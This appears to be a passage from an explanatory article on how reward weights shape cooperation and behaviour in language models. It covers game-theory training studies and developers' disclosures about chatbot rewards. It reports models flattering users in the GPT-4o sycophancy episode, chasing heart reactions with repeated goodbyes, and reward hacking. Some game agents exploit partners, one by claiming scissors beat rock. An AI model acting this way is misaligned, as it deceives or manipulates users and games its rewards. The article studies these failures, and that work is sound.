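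The researchers then tested the trained models on four other games, with new labels for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The model trained on the norm almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them. The model trained on total payoff cooperated in every game, even where defecting would have produced a higher total. In one game, mutual "defection" pays 4 each, mutual "cooperation" pays 1 each, and different moves pay nothing. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average total of 4 and cooperating produces 1. The model had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the total in whichever game it was playing.

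Some of the apparent transfer may come from the order of the labels. In training, "action1" meant cooperate. The new labels were "action3" and "action4", with cooperation again first, so a model that learned to pick the first option would look cooperative in every game. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the payoff-trained model looked highly moral because it kept choosing "action2". Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. But label order cannot fully explain the norm-trained model's behaviour, because in the tests it mostly cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection.

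### Imitating an agent with a known weight

Lu and colleagues used homo moralis as a training target. They trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, rather than reinforcement learning. The weight on the universal rule, which they call κ, determined what those answers recommended, but the model never received a reward.

They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one for κ = 0 and one for κ = 0.5. They trained each version on 400 generated examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, with the best strategy for that κ and the reasoning behind it. They then had the models play 18 versions of three games, 50 times each, and estimated the coefficients that best explained the models' choices. The formula also included envy and guilt, which they had set to zero when generating the examples.

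| Player | Intended κ | Recovered κ | Intended guilt | Recovered guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | – | 0.05 | – | 0.61 |
| Payoff-only version | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Moral version | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.44 |
| People in an earlier experiment | – | 0.10 | – | 0.24 |

The moral version came fairly close to its target κ, but the payoff-only version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17 when it should have fallen to zero. The two versions ended 0.23 apart instead of the intended 0.5. Both also kept some of the original model's apparent guilt, so κ alone does not describe how either one plays.

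Part of the mismatch may come from the estimation. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to identify when a player expects others to act as it does, because its payoff against the expected opponent is then close to its payoff against a copy of itself. They treat the coefficients as a summary of behaviour rather than a measurement of something inside the model.

But some of the choices were wrong for the intended objective. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff-only model always cooperated when it moved first. Based on its stated prediction of the other player's behaviour, cooperating would earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect this happened because cooperation was the best first move in many of their training examples. In the ultimatum game, which was not in the training data, the same model always refused an offer of 15 points,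 even though refusing left it with 10. The original GPT-4o accepted that offer 54 per cent of the time.

The moral version also departed from its formula when the models set prices for two competing firms. With a prompt that emphasised competition, it charged less than the Nash equilibrium price. If the universal rule covers only the two firms, it should raise prices, because both firms earn more when both charge more. The low prices benefited customers, but they suggest that the model had learned something looser than "do what would pay best if everyone did it".

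### Anticipating how the other agent learns

Opponent-aware training may lead an agent to cooperate without a second value, even if its objective is only its own payoff. In ordinary training, an agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent-aware methods account for the fact that the partner is also learning, so the agent's current move can change what the partner does later.

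In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They first trained several open models with a version of GRPO that rewarded each player for its own payoff. In all three games, every model ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated at the start.

In Trust-and-Split, the most complex game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player averages 50 per round. If both always demand everything, each averages 27.5.

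The researchers trained one group of models on their own payoff and another on the sum of both players' payoffs, which is equivalent to giving the partner's payoff a weight of ω = 0.5. They trained a third group with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-aware method. They then paired the groups.

| First player | Second player | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5, 27.5 |
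| Summed payoffs | Summed payoffs | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Summed payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed payoffs | 44.9, 37.1 |

The third row shows a direct test of language models with different weights, and the result matches the theory of the exploited altruist. The model trained on summed payoffs earned 17.5, less than greedy players earn from each other. Its partner gained almost nothing by being greedy, since two cooperators earn 49.9 each.

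Advantage Alignment changes what the model learns from each round. Ordinary training strengthens actions in proportion to the model's own advantage, measured here against the average of comparable games. Advantage Alignment instead uses

own advantage + c × partner's advantage

The coefficient c is a discounted sum of the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, multiplied by a strength setting. With a strength of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an advantage of 1 in the previous round makes c equal to 0.81, and an advantage of −1 makes it −0.81. The coefficient acts like a ratio weight on the partner's payoff, but it changes from round to round and can be negative. The model learns to help its partner when recent rounds have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly. The formula assumes that the partner favours actions with higher expected returns, so the extra term serves the model's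 own payoff rather than a second value.

The resulting models behaved much like tit-for-tat players. A new payoff-only model learned to cooperate when the researchers trained it against a fixed Advantage Alignment model. A payoff-only model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

Which approach earns more depends on the partners. Training on summed payoffs works better among models trained the same way (an average of 49.9 versus 41.6), while Advantage Alignment works better against greedy models (26.2 versus 17.5). By these averages, a model trained on summed payoffs earns more if slightly more than half of its partners share its training and the rest are greedy.

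Advantage Alignment still requires the designer to choose a coefficient, which Piche and colleagues set to 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the game. At zero, every run became greedy. When the coefficient was too high, models could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves. Even with the chosen coefficients, two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

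The comparison by Piche and colleagues leaves out rewards whose second value depends on the partner's behaviour, such as the combined reward of Tennant and colleagues. That reward also seems to produce something like tit-for-tat, and it requires only the partner's last move. The results of Piche and colleagues therefore show the weakness of unconditional concern for a partner rather than of second values in general.

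### Opponent awareness with and without a second value

Opponent awareness can also make an agent more exploitative. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one Gemma 2 2B model, the shaper, to maximise its payoff over several games in a row against an ordinary learner that updated after each game. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its policy only after the whole series. When two ordinary learners played each other, they defected and earned 1 each per round. When an ordinary learner played the shaper, it kept cooperating while the shaper defected, so the learner earned 0.10 per round and the shaper earned 3.96.

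The two methods may have led to such different results because their training partners differed. The Advantage Alignment models trained against current and earlier versions of themselves, so exploiting a partner would have led to retaliation. The shaper trained against a partner that did not account for the shaper's learning.

In a second experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, but left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The pair almost always cooperated, and the partner earned 2.86 out of a possible 3. Ordinary learners in this variant still ended in mutual defection. Opponent awareness let the shaper lead its partner to cooperate.

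They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. This moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. The results are opposite because the bonus rewards only mutual cooperation, while the sum also makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector.

### Training on a group's reward

A shared reward removes the conflict between individual and group payoff during training, but agents trained this way may not cooperate in new situations. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The agents were all copies of the model and learned from the team's total reward, with no separate credit for individual contributions.

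The researchers tested versions from different stages of training in cooperation games. Contributions to a public good peaked at step 100, then collapsed and had only partly recovered by step 200. Cooperation held up when the game enforced it or when agents benefited from it within the episode, but declined when it depended on trust. In a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents, only four joined the first hunt in one late run. Some of the agents then chose the safe option, reasoning that too few others would join. The agents' written reasoning did not become more self-interested as training went on.

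Stag hunt theory describes this problem of trust. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. They also kept the reward scheme fixed and did not vary how much an agent's own contribution counted.

### Weights given in a prompt

A researcher can also describe a preference in the prompt without training the model further. This shows whether the model can play a character with that preference, but not what a model learns when the preference is weighted in its reward.

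In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the social value orientations of real people. The models then played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The pot grows each turn, and whoever stops takes three-quarters of it. Models with more prosocial orientations were generally less likely to stop early, and the orientations brought the models' choices closer to those of human players. But in one version of the game, tossing a coin at every turn matched the human results better than six of the eight models did.

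Without an assigned profile, the models had no stable orientation. Their measured scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The study therefore shows that a model can choose moves that fit a stated preference, but not that it has a fixed objective weight researchers could infer from its choices.

Prompts were less reliable than training in the studies that compared them. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either self-interested or moral, and it cooperated at high rates either way, largely regardless of the payoffs. Piche and colleagues told a model to play tit-for-tat, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complex games. Tennant and colleagues tried moral prompts on their untrained model, but it gave too few legal answers for a comparison.

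Untrained models can also respond to changes that should make no difference. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. The models' cooperation changed with the stakes, even though scaling does not change the best moves for a player that cares only about its own payoff or for one that also puts a fixed weight on its partner's. A model trained with a fixed penalty would have a good reason to respond to the stakes, because the penalty of 3 that Tennant and colleagues used would no longer deter defection at ten times the payoffs.

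## Deployed chatbots: what developers have disclosed about reward weights

Developers mostly keep the rewards used to train commercial chatbots private, but some have described theirs in training reports or when explaining a mistake. Rewards for correct answers and users' approval come closest to a material payoff, though none of the disclosed rewards is strictly one. Rewards for safety, honesty and keeping to one language resemble a second value.

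### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI trains the model on several rewards at once and acknowledges that their relative weights shape the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users'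 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The automated tests before release generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results. The A/B test was probably a poor check on this change, because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on those ratings even if its answers are no better.

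By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to be willing to block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would let some volunteers try new versions early, announce even subtle updates, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

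### What the accounts imply about weights

OpenAI published no coefficients, but adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's coefficient stays the same. Suppose the primary reward had a coefficient of 0.7 and the others had 0.3 in total. Adding a reward with a coefficient of 0.3 would cut the primary reward's share of the total from 70 to 54 per cent. Its effective weight could fall further if the new scores varied more between answers than the old ones.

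Whether this happened is unknown. OpenAI's list of possible causes included memory and fresher data, which are not rewards. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the new reward, which would isolate the reward's effect. The accounts also differ slightly on what was new. The first presents thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, while the second describes an additional reward in this update.

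The episode is good evidence that a change in training, including a change in the mix of rewards, altered a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It cannot show what effect halving the weight on thumbs ratings would have had. Sycophancy might have halved, or it might have disappeared once the weight fell below some threshold, as hitting people disappeared above a threshold in the civility game.

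### A reward against sycophancy, and one that favoured goblins

When training its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not account for the whole decline. OpenAI did not disclose the weight of this reward either.

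A later case shows that a reward can affect behaviour in settings where the developer never applied it. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI rewarded the model for playing it well. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the other settings.

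OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. The company thinks the habit carried over from one setting to the other, and that reusing the model's own answers as training examples could have reinforced it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to discourage mentions of goblins. A reward given zero weight in some settings may therefore still influence the model's behavior there.

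### Technical reports with formulas

Developers have published more detail about reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. *Magistral* (2025), by the French company Mistral, gives the most exact figures. Details also appear in two reports on Chinese models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Kimi k1.5* (2025), and in Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

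| Report | How the rewards combine | What the developers observed |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.1 for correct format, 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for keeping to one language, and a length penalty of up to 0.1; nothing if the format is wrong | Early models without the language bonus often mixed languages |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Accuracy and format at equal weight, plus a reward for keeping to one language | The language reward slightly lowered performance |
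| *Kimi k1.5* | Correctness plus w times a length reward | The length reward could slow early training |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | 0.5 to 1 for a correct answer and −1 to −0.5 for a wrong one, depending on length, plus a penalty for repetition | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | A preference score plus length adjustments, with separate coefficients for the workings and the answer | Without the adjustments, responses grew rapidly, mostly in the workings, which the grader did not judge |

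With Mistral's numbers, every correct answer in the right format scores at least 0.9 and every wrong one at most 0.2. As with the conditional length reward in the maths experiment, correctness is guaranteed to take priority only when comparing single answers. On average, always keeping to one language rather than never doing so adds the same reward as an 11-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Mistral reports that its model kept its performance on reasoning tasks, so the model apparently did not have to give up accuracy to keep to one language. The bonus may not explain all of the improvement in language consistency, because Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages.

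DeepSeek found a small loss of performance when it compared training with and without its language reward. It added this reward directly, without a smaller coefficient like Mistral's 0.1. The larger weight might explain the loss, but the two companies used different models and data, so comparing their reports cannot confirm this.

The length reward in *Kimi k1.5* compares answers to the same prompt. A correct answer receives

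0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

For a correct answer, the length reward runs from 0.5 if it is the shortest in the group to −0.5 if it is the longest. A wrong answer receives the same amount if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so it gets no bonus for being short. The developers multiply the result by a weight, w, whose value they do not give, and add it to a correctness reward of 1 or 0. A correct answer therefore scores at least 1 − 0.5w and a wrong one at most 0, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one as long as w is below 2.

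A coefficient also doesn't specify how long a reward applies. The Kimi developers trained without the length reward at first and then added it at a constant strength. DeepSeek used rewards from models of human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. It had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers.

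### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

OpenAI has disclosed one formula that has no weight at all. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, the company trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts with the reward

helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative when the model cannot do what the user asked. The table uses invented scores to compare the product with a weighted sum in which ω is the weight on safety.

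| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum at ω = 0.2 | Sum at ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Detailed answer, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | **0.63** | **0.86** | 0.74 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.90** |

A weighted sum with a low ω ranks dangerous instructions above safe guidance. The product never does, because a safety score of zero makes the whole product zero, however helpful the answer is. But it does not give safety strict priority, since the detailed answer with a minor violation still ranks above the safe one. With the product, the trade-off depends on the graders' scores. If they gave the minor violation 0.5 instead of 0.7, its product would fall to 0.45 and the safe guidance would rank higher.

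Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with the older method of training a model either to comply or to refuse. They tested two models, meant to differ only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The experiment does not show that multiplying works better than adding, because the new training changed the example answers as well as the reward, and neither model used a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety.

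Research from Google comes closer to testing that. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* that developers often average several rewards. They transformed each reward so that improving a low score counted for more than improving a high one. Models trained this way scored as more helpful and less harmful than models trained on ordinary averages.

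### A live test at three weights

Meta has published a comparison of different reward weights tested on real users, which the GPT-4o accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward. The third reward was a prediction of whether a user would give the response a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that about one in 1,000 responses receives. The researchers varied only the weight on this reward, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from users of the Meta AI chatbot.

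| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose roughly in proportion to the weight. The drop in helpfulness was four times as large when the weight tripled. The estimated increase in Love reactions at the lower positive weight is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both positive weights.

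The model became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even though the user had not tried to leave. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, but the model still asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a change that a developer looking only for obvious reward hacking would have missed.

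These results make it more plausible that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, although Meta used a different signal and did not measure sycophancy. Other developers cannot use them to choose a safe weight for their chatbots. Meta tested only three settings, so it is unclear whether the repeated goodbyes appeared suddenly or gradually as the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Meta also used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so its weights determined how much each kind of training counted, not how the model should trade helpfulness against hearts within a single answer.

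Han and colleagues considered 0.1 a healthy balance. For future training, they suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, much as Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct.
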